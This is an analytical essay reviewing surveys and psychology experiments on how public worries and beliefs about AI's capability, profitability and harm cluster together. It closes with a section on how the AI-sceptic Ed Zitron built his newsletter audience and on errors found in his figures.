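The most direct evidence that worries about AI cluster in the public comes from Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychology studies. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes a survey of 403 people in the United States in October 2025. The researchers searched the internet for common concerns about AI and settled on 16:

- low-quality AI content, plagiarism, misinformation, scams, and people secretly passing off AI work as their own
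- job losses, inequality, and concentration of power
- ideological bias, and discrimination
- authoritarian control, autonomous weapons, ceding control to AI, and superintelligence
- romantic and other relationships with AI, and suffering by AI systems themselves

Participants saw the concerns one at a time in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The average rating was only 0.14 higher with the longer version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

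Participants were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. They were least concerned, by a wide margin, about AI suffering, the only item to average below 2 ("somewhat concerned"). Three-quarters of participants averaged above 2 across the whole list. Forty-three percent reported more concern about society than about their own lives, and 2.4% reported the reverse.

All 16 concerns correlated positively with one another, with an average *r* of 0.48, so one concern accounts for about 23% of the variation in another. For example, if the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who is more worried than the typical participant about job losses has about a 66% chance of also being more worried than most about deepfakes, compared with 50% if the two concerns were unrelated.

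The factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for about half of the variation in all the answers. Travis M. presents this as a second piece of evidence, but it follows almost entirely from the first. Put every rating on a common scale with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and add up each person's 16 ratings. If the concerns were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be 16. Each concern also overlaps with 15 others, and each overlap adds 0.48 on average, which brings the variance to 16 + (16 × 15 × 0.48), or about 131. That is 8.2 times what unrelated concerns would produce. The shortcut is

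1 + (15 × 0.48) = 8.2

and 8.2 is 51% of 16. The calculation is exact if every pair correlates equally and a close approximation if they differ moderately. Any list of 16 questions with an average correlation of 0.48 will have a first factor of about this size.

Two of the concerns make a good test because they assume opposite things about capability. People who dislike low-quality AI content are complaining that AI does things badly, while superintelligence is frightening only if AI becomes better than people at everything. Yet worry about one correlated positively with worry about the other. Travis M. doesn't give the figure in the text but reports that every correlation was significant at the 0.002 level, which with 403 people requires an *r* of at least about 0.15. The unreported figure could be close to that minimum, in which case worry about one would be a very weak predictor of worry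 about the other.

Participants' age, gender, education, income, class, religion, politics and self-rated knowledge of AI together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more worried. Political orientation made no difference to overall concern, although conservatives were a little less concerned about inequality (*r* = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). The correlation between self-rated knowledge and concern was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero.

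The political result is weaker than it appears because a sample of 403 can't reliably detect a correlation below about 0.1. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Democrats were seven percentage points more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, a correlation of roughly 0.07, which a sample of that size could miss. The test of knowledge is also weak at the extremes, where only one participant claimed no knowledge and ten claimed to be experts.

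The participants came from Positly, Clearer Thinking's own online recruitment platform, so they may be unusual in other ways too. A bigger problem is that all 16 questions had the same form. Some people use the top of any scale and others avoid it, and this habit alone makes answers correlate. It would have to account for nearly half the variation in every rating to explain the whole correlation of 0.48, which seems too much, but it could easily explain part of it.

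An earlier survey suggests that the result holds beyond one questionnaire. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about eight different worries, including a robot that recommends cancer treatment and kindergarten robots that look like kittens. They report a reliability score (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between the answers. Party identification again had no significant effect. They also asked whether AI would be negative or positive for jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life, and the average correlation among these five answers was higher, at about 0.70. The answers seem to reflect real attitudes rather than a habit of picking high numbers, which would raise scores for both worry and hope. Women scored higher on worry and lower on hope than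 men, while people who had used a chatbot scored lower on worry and higher on hope than people who hadn't.

These surveys measure a general level of worry about AI, but they had no questions about whether AI works as advertised. The Clearer Thinking list also left out the fear of a bubble, data centres' effects on their neighbours, and energy and water use, all of which became more prominent during the study. A low rating for superintelligence is also ambiguous, since one person may think superintelligence is impossible and another may look forward to it.

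### Usefulness, capability and risk

Many surveys find that people who see more risk in AI also see less benefit. In the most detailed, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people in Germany each judged 15 statements about the next decade, drawn at random from a list of 71. The statements ranged from AI driving cars by itself to AI becoming a family member. Participants rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how good or bad it was overall. Across participants, perceived risk and perceived benefit correlated at −0.64.

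A technology can be both risky and beneficial, as cars are. But the same inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit appears for nuclear power, gene technology and other contested technologies, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). Many people don't fit this pattern. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have agreed with both.

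"Useful" is also a different matter from "capable". A system that writes convincing propaganda is very capable, and most people would call it worse than useless. The German study comes closer to capability with its question about likelihood. People who expected more of the 71 statements to come true saw slightly more risk (*r* = 0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14), and were no more positive or negative overall. If believing that AI is weak went with believing that it is harmful, the first of those correlations should have been negative. Part of it may come from the list itself, which includes statements such as criminals misusing AI, where expecting the event is nearly the same as expecting harm. Still, this is evidence against the idea that the worried public mostly thinks AI is fake. (A slight majority of Americans also told Quinnipiac University Poll in March 2026 that AI was developing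 faster than they had expected, in a survey that found more concern than excitement.)

A second German survey separates usefulness from capability more clearly. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews conducted in June 2023 with a random sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each survey answer is a point and arrows connect answers that remain related after accounting for the others. They could then calculate, for example, how likely someone is to see AI as a risk, given how useful they think it is.

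| "AI will make everyday life easier" | See AI as a risk | See AI as an opportunity | Strongly fear AI will become uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 66% | 15% | 64% |
| Somewhat disagree | 49% | 27% | 43% |
| Somewhat agree | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| Strongly agree | 15% | 68% | 23% |

The remaining people saw AI as both a risk and an opportunity. Those who expected the least help from AI were by far the most likely to fear losing control of it. At first glance, they seem to hold the puzzling view that AI is both useless and about to take over.

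The survey also asked whether AI would produce content that nobody could distinguish from human work, which is much closer to a question about capability. The answers explained 0.3% of the variation in whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, compared with 50% for the question about everyday life. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would produce such content, 50% strongly feared it would become uncontrollable, compared with 44% of those who strongly disagreed and 26% of the two moderate groups. Fear may have been highest at both ends because some people prefer extreme answers.

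Cremaschi and colleagues call the belief that AI can make life easier the main driver of how people see AI. Their data can't show cause, since everyone answered all the questions in a single interview. In their diagram, the arrow runs the other way, from people's overall opinion of AI to their belief about everyday life. Someone who already dislikes AI may well refuse to admit that it could be convenient. Attitudes in June 2023 may also have been less settled than they are now.

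Support for regulation was almost unrelated to these views, because nearly everyone wanted it. Ninety per cent of German respondents favoured legal requirements for AI, and neither how useful they thought AI was nor whether they saw it as a risk or an opportunity explained any measurable share of the differences in support. Their opinion of the European Union's planned AI law mattered more, with support at 93% among those who found the law too weak and 73% among those who found it too strict. Voting intention made a small difference, with 94% support on the left and 88% on the right.

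The interviewers also let people who saw risks explain them in their own words, and in these answers the worries were much less closely related. Cremaschi and colleagues grouped the explanations into five themes, including jobs, loss of control and data. No single other theme explained more than 11% of the variation in who mentioned jobs. People who have given one reason often don't give a second, so open questions understate how much worries overlap, while a long list of rating scales probably overstates it.

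General attitudes to AI affect judgements of particular uses. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 Germans about public discussions in which either people or AI would do jobs such as summarising arguments. Participants were less willing to join when AI was involved, and the effect was stronger among those who saw AI as risky and weaker among those who saw it as beneficial.

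Opinions of AI are much more loosely connected to people's wider outlook. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used World Values Survey data from 40,960 respondents in 24 countries to sort people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. Among those who gave a clear answer, the share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups. Optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of a favourable view, but every group contained large numbers on both sides. Flanders and Nungsari had expected this from Converse's work, since parties and other groups in most countries have not yet made AI part of a wider set of beliefs.

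### What nobody has asked about profit

None of these studies covers whether AI companies can earn back what they spend. No published survey appears to report how the same people's views on capability, profit and harm correlate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared agreement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" with other beliefs, but those beliefs concerned safety and timelines, and the respondents were AI experts, not members of the general public.

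The survey would not be difficult to run. It would need several questions on each subject, some worded favourably and some unfavourably, to offset people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. It would also have to separate "AI can do this task" from "AI is useful to me". If the sceptical bundle exists in the public, people who doubt that AI works should also expect the companies to lose money and see the most harm. The German evidence suggests that the link between beliefs about capability and harm could be close to zero, or even reversed.

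So far, the combination of all three beliefs, about capability, profit and harm, has been documented among commentators but not among the public. Converse would have predicted roughly this. In 1958, candidates for Congress had far more connected opinions than voters did, and Converse expected newspaper editors and political writers to differ from voters in the same way. But the evidence on commentators is thin. It consists of examples, which are easy to find if you look for them, and nobody seems to have taken a fair sample of AI commentators and recorded their views on all three questions. An essay in The Philosophical Salon recalls a "fairly widespread form of denialism" which held that language models didn't work and were useless or harmful, and argues that this phase has ended now that so many employees quietly use AI at work. If that impression is right, some critics have dropped the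 claim about capability and kept the others.

Some profit sceptics treat AI as one case among several. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Ed Zitron lists the AI boom with other targets of his criticism since 2021, including NFTs (digital collectibles traded as investments), the social audio app Clubhouse and the campaign against remote work. He rejects the label of contrarian and says his criticisms share a "skepticism of power and capital".

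## Why people take on a whole set of beliefs

Someone who decides that chatbots are useless has no logical reason to worry more about data centres or to expect OpenAI to go bankrupt. Four psychological and social processes could still lead the same person to hold all three views. People may judge everything about AI from one overall feeling, or believe or disbelieve everything the companies say. They may also side with others who share their values, or copy whatever position their group happened to take first. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on other technologies and invented controversies. No published experiment appears to have tested them on beliefs about AI's capability, profitability and harm together.

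### A general feeling

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by their overall good or bad feeling about it, which psychologists call "affect". Working out the risks and benefits of nuclear power takes a lot of evidence, but most people know at once whether they like it. If people use this shortcut, learning that a technology is safer than they thought should also make it seem more useful, and learning that it is more useful should make it seem safer.

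Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this on 213 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Different students read different versions, each saying only that the benefits were high, the benefits were low, the risks were high or the risks were low. The low-risk text on nuclear power covered accident rates and federal regulation but not benefits. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Students who read that the benefits were high lowered their risk ratings for all three technologies.

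Many students didn't respond this way. The texts moved the intended rating about half the time, and in 45% of those cases the other rating also moved as predicted. Both changes therefore occurred in less than a quarter of all attempts.

In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items, including cars, pesticides and surfing, and gave about half the students only 5.2 seconds per rating. Across students, the correlation between an item's perceived risk and its perceived benefit averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. This fits the theory, because people with less time to think should rely more on feelings.

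Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four predictions held:

| What people read | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
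| Benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The failed prediction matters most for AI. People who learned that a technology had few benefits did not come to see it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may provoke stronger feelings than benefits do, or that people sense that society rarely tolerates a technology that is both useless and dangerous. If AI follows the same pattern, reading about its harms should make people think it less useful, but reading about a chatbot failing at arithmetic shouldn't make them more worried about harm. People who come to hold both sceptical beliefs would then tend to start with the one about harm.

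The experiments show that information about risk changes judgements of benefit but, as Efendic and colleagues point out, they don't show that a feeling causes the change. Some people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad". PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* reports that AI experts show the same inverse relationship between risk and benefit ratings as the public, and attributes it to the affect heuristic. But experts could also have good reasons to think that the most useful applications are the safer ones.

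A negative feeling about AI can explain why people who find it harmful also find it useless, since both views express disapproval. It explains less well why they would think AI incapable. Capability is neither good nor bad in itself, and in the German survey of 71 statements about AI, what people expected to happen was only weakly related to how much risk or benefit they saw.

### Trust in the companies

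Much of what people hear about AI comes from the companies that sell it. They announce that a new model is more capable, that profits will follow and that the safety tests went well. Few readers can check these claims, so each has to decide how far to believe the company, and that decision can determine what they believe about capability, profits and safety alike.

Suppose a reader thinks that a reliable company's claims are true 90% of the time and an unreliable company's 30% of the time. Let *t* be the reader's trust, meaning the probability that the company is reliable. The reader's credence in any one claim (how likely it seems, from 0 to 1) is then

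0.9*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*)

A reader whose trust in the company is 0.8 has a credence of 0.78 in its claims, and a reader whose trust is 0.2 has a credence of 0.42, whether the claims are about capability, profit or safety. The trusting reader thinks all three claims are probably true and the distrustful reader thinks all three are probably false, though neither has looked into any of them. Both are reasonable, given what they think of the company.

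News about one claim also affects belief in the others. Suppose the trusting reader finds out that the capability claim was false. A reliable company makes a false claim 10% of the time and an unreliable one 70% of the time, so by Bayes' rule trust falls from 0.8 to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

and credence in the profit and safety claims falls from 0.78 to 0.52. If the capability claim had turned out to be true, credence in the others would have risen only to 0.85. A trusting audience gives a company little extra credit for being right and punishes it heavily for being wrong. The distrustful reader has more room to improve, and a single confirmed claim would raise that reader's credence in the others from 0.42 to 0.56.

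Some people distrusted AI companies before they had promised anything. In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, an essay sympathetic to the critics, Diehl blames a decade of disappointments, including cryptocurrencies, the metaverse and the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. Diehl adds that talk of "building god" and curing all diseases makes it hard to take the industry's more modest claims seriously. In the example, a reader with this distrust would begin with a low *t*. The essay is one observer's explanation of the hostility, but it shows how distrust could spread from one technology to the next.

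Some company leaders warn that AI could cause human extinction. People who distrust those leaders should discount the warning, perhaps seeing it as a way to make the product sound powerful, while still believing reports of harm that the companies deny. They would worry about jobs and copyright but not about superintelligence. A general dislike of AI wouldn't produce this split. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried more about jobs and copyright also tended to worry more about superintelligence, which fits a general dislike better, although the link may be weak.

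The closest experiment concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes how researchers presented arguments about its risks and benefits as the views of fictional policy experts. Participants tended to agree with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever side that expert took. Like the reader in the example, they let their opinion of a source decide what they believed about a technology, but they judged the source by its values, while the reader judges a company by how often it is right.

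### Group values

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues use the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to form beliefs about risks and benefits that fit their values. People find it easier to believe that something they admire is good for society than that it is dangerous. Someone who admires private business will be reluctant to accept that a factory is poisoning a river, because that would justify restricting business, while someone who blames business for inequality will find the same claim easy to believe.

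Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this in December 2006 on about 1,850 Americans. They measured values on two scales. The first, from hierarchical to egalitarian, covers whether rights and resources should depend on distinctions such as class and gender. The second, from individualist to communitarian, covers whether people should look after themselves or society should guarantee their basic needs.

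Nanotechnology suited the test because hardly anyone had firm views about it. One group of about 1,500 people read only a brief definition. Of these, 81% had heard little or nothing about the subject, but 89% still said whether its risks outweighed its benefits. A second group of about 350 also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and a paragraph on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. On the scale below, 1 means that the risks greatly outweigh the benefits and 4 means the reverse.

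| Participants | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |

The information did not change the average view of nanotechnology, but it increased disagreement between people with different values. Egalitarian communitarians had been slightly keener on the technology than hierarchical individualists, but were clearly less keen after reading the same two paragraphs. The difference between liberals and conservatives also reversed. However, the shifts were small for a four-point scale, and the researchers had only about 350 participants who read the information to divide among the value groups. They also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction.

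The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), uses the result to argue that people do not warm to a technology as they learn about it. Participants who said they already knew a lot about nanotechnology were much more favourable to it, but giving information to the others did not make them more favourable. More likely, people who like technology read more about it. This may also be why Americans who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to expect good from it.

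Group values and general feelings are hard to separate in this study. Kahan and colleagues also asked people how nanotechnology made them feel, and the answers predicted their views of its risks better than anything else, including their values. Including these feelings raised the share of variation in those views that the researchers could explain from 18% to 29%. People's values may shape their feelings, which then shape their judgements. But asking people whether they feel good about nanotechnology is similar to asking whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

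Cultural cognition predicts that people with different values will disagree more about AI as they learn more about it. It also predicts that each group's position will depend on what it associates with AI. In a further experiment that Kahan and Rejeski summarise, emphasising nanotechnology's use in consumer goods made individualists see more benefit in it and made egalitarians and communitarians see more risk. Emphasising its use in monitoring pollution had the opposite effect. Egalitarians might therefore be less hostile to AI if they associated it mainly with environmental inspectors and public hospitals rather than with Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

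So far, values seem to explain only a little of the American public's worry about AI. Democrats and Republicans differ by only a few points on many poll questions about it, and the Clearer Thinking survey found no relationship between politics and overall concern. But neither the polls nor the survey measured egalitarianism or individualism directly. Values may also matter more among committed critics and promoters, who know and care more about AI.

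### Early movers

A group's position on a new issue may also arise by chance. In an opinion cascade, people copy those who spoke before them, so a few early opinions can determine what thousands of people later believe. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having ten separate groups of participants, called "worlds", form opinions on the same issues independently of one another.

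The main experiment recruited 2,271 Americans, split evenly between Democrats and Republicans. They agreed or disagreed with up to 20 statements on topics such as robot lawyers, professional jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers chose statements that few people had strong or partisan opinions about. In eight of the ten separate groups, or "worlds", participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and their own answers updated this information for the next person. In the other two, they saw nothing about earlier answers.

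Without that information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. With it, the average gap between them grew from about 10 percentage points to between 21 and 29, depending on how strongly participants identified with their party. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. For any two of the eight worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides on an issue was 49%.

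The first ten people to answer had a large influence. The party gap among them correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. In the worlds without influence, the gap reflects how much each party liked the statement for its own sake. That gap correlated at only 0.18 with the gap in the worlds with influence.

The experiment also produced bundles of beliefs. Of the 190 possible pairs of statements, 129 were significantly correlated in at least one of the eight worlds. But on average, the correlations in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another. In two worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think that life would be better in 100 years, and in a third they were more likely to think so. A political scientist who saw only one of these worlds might well have invented a philosophy to explain why the two beliefs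 were linked.

Macy and colleagues made it easy to conform by colouring the statements red or blue and asking people to answer "as a" Democrat or Republican. In a second version, 2,310 participants first had to explain their party's position and predict which party would agree, with a $100 prize at stake. Many predicted the opposite of what earlier answers suggested. The first ten people had less influence (0.42), and the statements' own appeal to each party became the better predictor (0.69). People who take a side early seem to have the most influence when others have few reasons of their own for choosing one.

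Many people had their own reasons for their views on AI. Illustrators would have objected to image generators whoever spoke first, because the generators threatened their income. A cascade, in which people follow those who spoke first, is more plausible for questions on which most people have no direct experience, such as how much water data centres use or whether AI companies will ever make money. It could also explain why particular grievances ended up on the same side. The parties have already swapped places on which is more worried about AI, so the link between party and views on AI was evidently not fixed at the start, though the change of president may also have contributed to the swap.

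### "It doesn't work" and "it will take our jobs"

Some critics argue both that AI doesn't work and that it will take people's jobs. Morris writes that these arguments "appear to be in conflict with each other", because many Denial narratives portray AI as ineffective yet expect people to adopt it quickly enough to cause harm. If the claims do contradict each other, that would suggest people believe them for some reason other than the evidence, such as a dislike of AI.

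The obvious reply is that an employer can replace a worker with something worse. Morris's own summary of the critics describes companies doing this, replacing people with "low-performing systems" that do the work less well. Suppose a customer service worker costs $50,000 a year, answers 10,000 questions and gets 95% of them right, while a chatbot answers the same questions for $5,000 and gets 80% right. Replacing the worker saves $45,000 and produces 1,500 more wrong answers, so the company gains if each extra wrong answer costs it less than $30. If most customers who get a wrong answer just give up, those answers may cost the company almost nothing.

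Morris accepts the economics behind this reply. Arguing against critics who expect AI to be perfect, Morris notes that society may accept slightly less accuracy on some tasks in return for lower costs. Morris sees this trade as a reason to use AI, but a harm critic objects to it because the company keeps the savings while customers get worse answers and the worker loses a job.

Diehl suggests another way mediocre AI could replace people. Some office jobs, for instance in marketing, consulting and middle management, consist largely of producing reports and presentations that nobody much values. AI doesn't have to be very good to do that work.

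Whether the two claims conflict therefore depends on what each one means:

| "AI doesn't work" | "AI will take jobs" | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| It makes more mistakes than people do | Employers will use it because it is cheaper | No |
| It can't do the work yet | It will do the work in ten years | Only if the speaker also thinks it won't improve |
| It can't do the work at all | Employers who believe the marketing will lay people off | No, but many of the jobs should come back |
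| It is no use to anyone | It will replace millions of workers permanently | Yes |
| It will never do most jobs acceptably | Almost nobody will have a job | Yes |

Morris doesn't name anyone who holds both beliefs in any of the conflicting pairs. Members of a camp can also contradict one another without any of them contradicting themselves. Maggie Simmons, the Denver student, expects AI to take her classmates' jobs, but she didn't tell NPR that AI doesn't work. A reader who sees her comment next to one from a capability sceptic might conclude that "the critics" believe both.

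Adding the belief that AI is unprofitable makes the position harder to defend. The reply works only if AI is cheap, and some profit sceptics think it is cheap because its makers are selling it at a loss. In the example, if each wrong answer costs the company $10, the extra mistakes cost $15,000 a year, so the chatbot is worth using only if its price is below $35,000. If its maker has to charge more than that to survive, the company should hire a person again. Someone who holds all three beliefs would have to expect either that the job losses will be temporary or that AI will stay cheap even after its current makers fail.

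The reply shows that the critics can be consistent, but they may still be wrong about why jobs disappear. In software, Morris reports layoffs at companies that rely more on AI coding tools, and slower hiring of junior programmers. The tools are good. One model Morris cites scored 87.6% on SWE-Bench, a test of real programming problems. In software, at least, AI seems to threaten jobs mainly because it works.

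### Telling the explanations apart

The contradiction charge suggests an experiment in which researchers show people convincing evidence that AI does some job well, then ask how worried they are about job losses. People who reason from the evidence should become more worried, while those who rely on a general feeling about AI should become less worried, because evidence that makes AI look better also makes everything about it seem less threatening.

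The same experiment could test whether changing one belief changes the others, as it should if the beliefs all depend on a feeling or on trust in the companies. If people instead take each belief separately from their group, a critic could accept that chatbots work and remain just as worried about everything else, because the group hasn't changed its mind. Coppock and Green found roughly this in politics, where changing someone's opinion on one issue barely affected related ones. Finucane and colleagues found that changing beliefs about a single technology's risks or benefits did affect the other. Beliefs about AI's capability, profits and harms could follow either pattern.

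Researchers could test whether a general feeling about AI or distrust better explains why these beliefs go together by telling participants that an AI company had lied about its revenue. Under both explanations, people should become more doubtful of the company's claims about capability and safety. But if the company has also warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, distrust should make people take the warning less seriously, while a worse feeling about AI should make them more afraid. Researchers could also put participants under time pressure, which should make their beliefs about AI more strongly correlated if they are relying on feelings.

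Trust based on a good record is easy to confuse with trust based on shared values, because people often credit those who share their values with better judgement. An experiment could separate the two by offering participants one expert who shares their values but has usually been wrong, and another who doesn't but has usually been right. The nanotechnology research gives some idea of what to expect, as Kahan and Rejeski report that people from different groups moved closer together when they saw experts with values like their own on both sides. This suggests that values influence opinions partly by determining whom people believe. They must also work in other ways, because the two balanced paragraphs, which had no named author, also divided people.

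If values determine which side people take, egalitarians should end up on the same side nearly every time history is rerun, but if early movers do, their side should vary between runs. Researchers could test this by using Macy and colleagues' method with unfamiliar questions about AI, such as whether an AI agent should be allowed to open a bank account, provided they also measured participants' values. The older disputes over art, jobs and data centres are probably too familiar by now for a laboratory test. For those, researchers could compare countries or online communities in which different people spoke first, and check whether the same beliefs ended up together.

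## How sceptical newsletters build an audience

People who distrust AI companies may trust a writer instead, so it matters how such writers find readers and who pays them. The best-documented case among the sceptics is Ed Zitron, a former games journalist who runs a public relations firm and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu calls Zitron the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen.

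### From 300 readers to 105,000

Zitron's newsletter began with 300 readers, according to *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom* (Molloy, 2025). For its first few years it was a free sideline. In an early post, *Elon's Gordian Knot*, Zitron invited readers to "kick me a few dollars" if they liked the work, and pointed them to a chat room and a podcast of 15-minute interviews. He wrote mainly then about what he called the Rot Economy, the idea that technology companies make their products worse because investors reward growth above all else.

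Published counts of Ed Zitron's subscribers differ widely, mostly because they come from different dates. At the end of 2024, Zitron reported 49,250 in his post *Thank You* and recalled having 22,000 a year earlier. The Financial Times put the number above 75,000 in September 2025, in a profile excerpted in *The tech blogger who doesn't hold back* (Roush, 2025). A month later WIRED put it above 80,000, as quoted in *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025). *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, a critical article published by The Argument in spring 2026, still used the 80,000 figure. The highest count is in Zitron's *About Where's Your Ed At*, an undated page that gives mid-2027 as the expected date for his book. WIRED had expected the book in 2026, so the page is probably the most recent of these sources.

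| Date | Subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 300 | Molloy |
| End of 2023 | 22,000 | Zitron |
| End of 2024 | 49,250 | Zitron |
| September 2025 | Over 75,000 | Financial Times, in Roush |
| October 2025 | Over 80,000 | WIRED, in Roush |
| Undated, probably 2026 | 105,000 | Zitron |

All the later figures probably came from Zitron originally, and they include free subscribers. He says that 55–60% of subscribers open a typical email. That would be about 60,000 people, though open rates tend to overstate how many people open an email because some email programs load messages automatically.

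The mailing list for Zitron's newsletter more than doubled in 2024, the year he first wrote about companies' finances and started a weekly podcast, *Better Offline*. He told Hickey in *Numlock Sunday* that Cool Zone Media, part of the broadcaster iHeartRadio, had approached him in late 2023 because the newsletter had the voice it wanted. Anti-AI feeling was also growing on social media in 2024, so it's hard to say which of these brought in the readers. The podcast has reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows, but iHeartRadio wouldn't give the Financial Times the show's listener numbers.

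Zitron later added a paid tier, which existed by July 2025, when Bored Reading, a site that collects the openings of blog posts, copied a pitch for it at $7 a month or $70 a year. The prices were the same in autumn 2026, with an $18 quarterly option added. Free posts now open with the pitch. *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026) offers subscribers a weekly newsletter of 10,000 to 18,000 words, and *AI Had Better Work Out* (Zitron, 2026) offers one that "dives deep into the finances of the AI bubble". Between 22 July and 1 September 2026, Zitron featured twelve posts on the newsletter's home page, each with an estimated reading time of 25 to 50 minutes. Five were for paying readers only.

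### The publicist and his readers

In his WIRED profile, Tommy Craggs calls all this "an improbable little empire". He credits Zitron's success to an aggrieved style and the volume of his output, and wonders in passing whether Zitron would be less offended by the chief executives he attacks if their companies were making billions.

The profile also covers Zitron's day job in public relations. His firm, EZPR, works mostly for technology companies, including some in AI, according to Longreads, a site that recommends long articles. He therefore earns part of his living publicising the kind of company he tells readers is part of a bubble. Craggs writes that he doesn't hide this but rarely discusses it. Luu takes the profile as a reason to doubt that Zitron means what he writes. But a publicist trying to please AI clients would presumably praise the industry, so the conflict of interest doesn't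 explain why his newsletter is so negative. Zitron told Hickey that public relations work had taught him how companies and journalists each operate.

People disagree about what draws Zitron's readers. Craggs, in a passage that Longreads quotes, writes that Zitron offers "the seductive promise of some great comeuppance" to people who see little justice elsewhere. Eric Newcomer, a journalist who also hosts an AI conference, told Zitron in Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) that he was selling people what they wanted to hear, namely that nothing was happening in AI.

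Zitron replied that he hears from teachers, academics, janitors, line cooks and many technology workers, and that he represents "a person who loves technology watching the tech industry ruin it". In *Thank You* he described readers who feel "the same frustration and outrage" as he does. His explanation and Newcomer's could both be right, since people can share a writer's frustration and also enjoy having their opinions confirmed, but nobody seems to have surveyed the readers.

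### Claims, figures and villains

Zitron's conclusions are firm. He has written, "I do not think this is a real industry." When the public radio programme On the Media asked how he could be sure of a collapse, he said, "I feel it in my soul." When Newcomer asked what would change his mind, he said that the models would have to stop hallucinating (stating falsehoods as fact) completely and forever, which he considers impossible. Newcomer objected that people make mistakes too, but Zitron answered that he saw no reason to lower his standards when the companies promise to replace half of white-collar workers.

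Critics who take a firm position are easy to book as guests. On the Media interviewed Ed Zitron in January 2025 (*Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, WNYC Studios), just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled the industry with a cheap model. Slate and Vanity Fair have interviewed him too. In Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, the blogger Nick Heer complains that the media keep casting Zitron as the AI sceptic when "more qualified, sober, and accurate options" exist. Zitron, a publicist, also makes booking easy by giving producers a phone number on his website and promising to come well prepared.

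The posts support these claims with many figures on revenue, spending and debt. Luu thinks the figures matter mainly because they give the writer authority. Readers who are angry about AI can cite someone who shares their anger and has "looked at the numbers", without following the calculations themselves.

Some of Zitron's calculations are wrong. In one spreadsheet, he estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and suggested that there was a problem with the company's own account. Luu reports that Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet and found that it left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one. The discrepancy disappeared once Lee corrected the dates. Luu suspects that most of Zitron's factual claims have problems, but didn't check a random sample and concedes that this is a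 guess.

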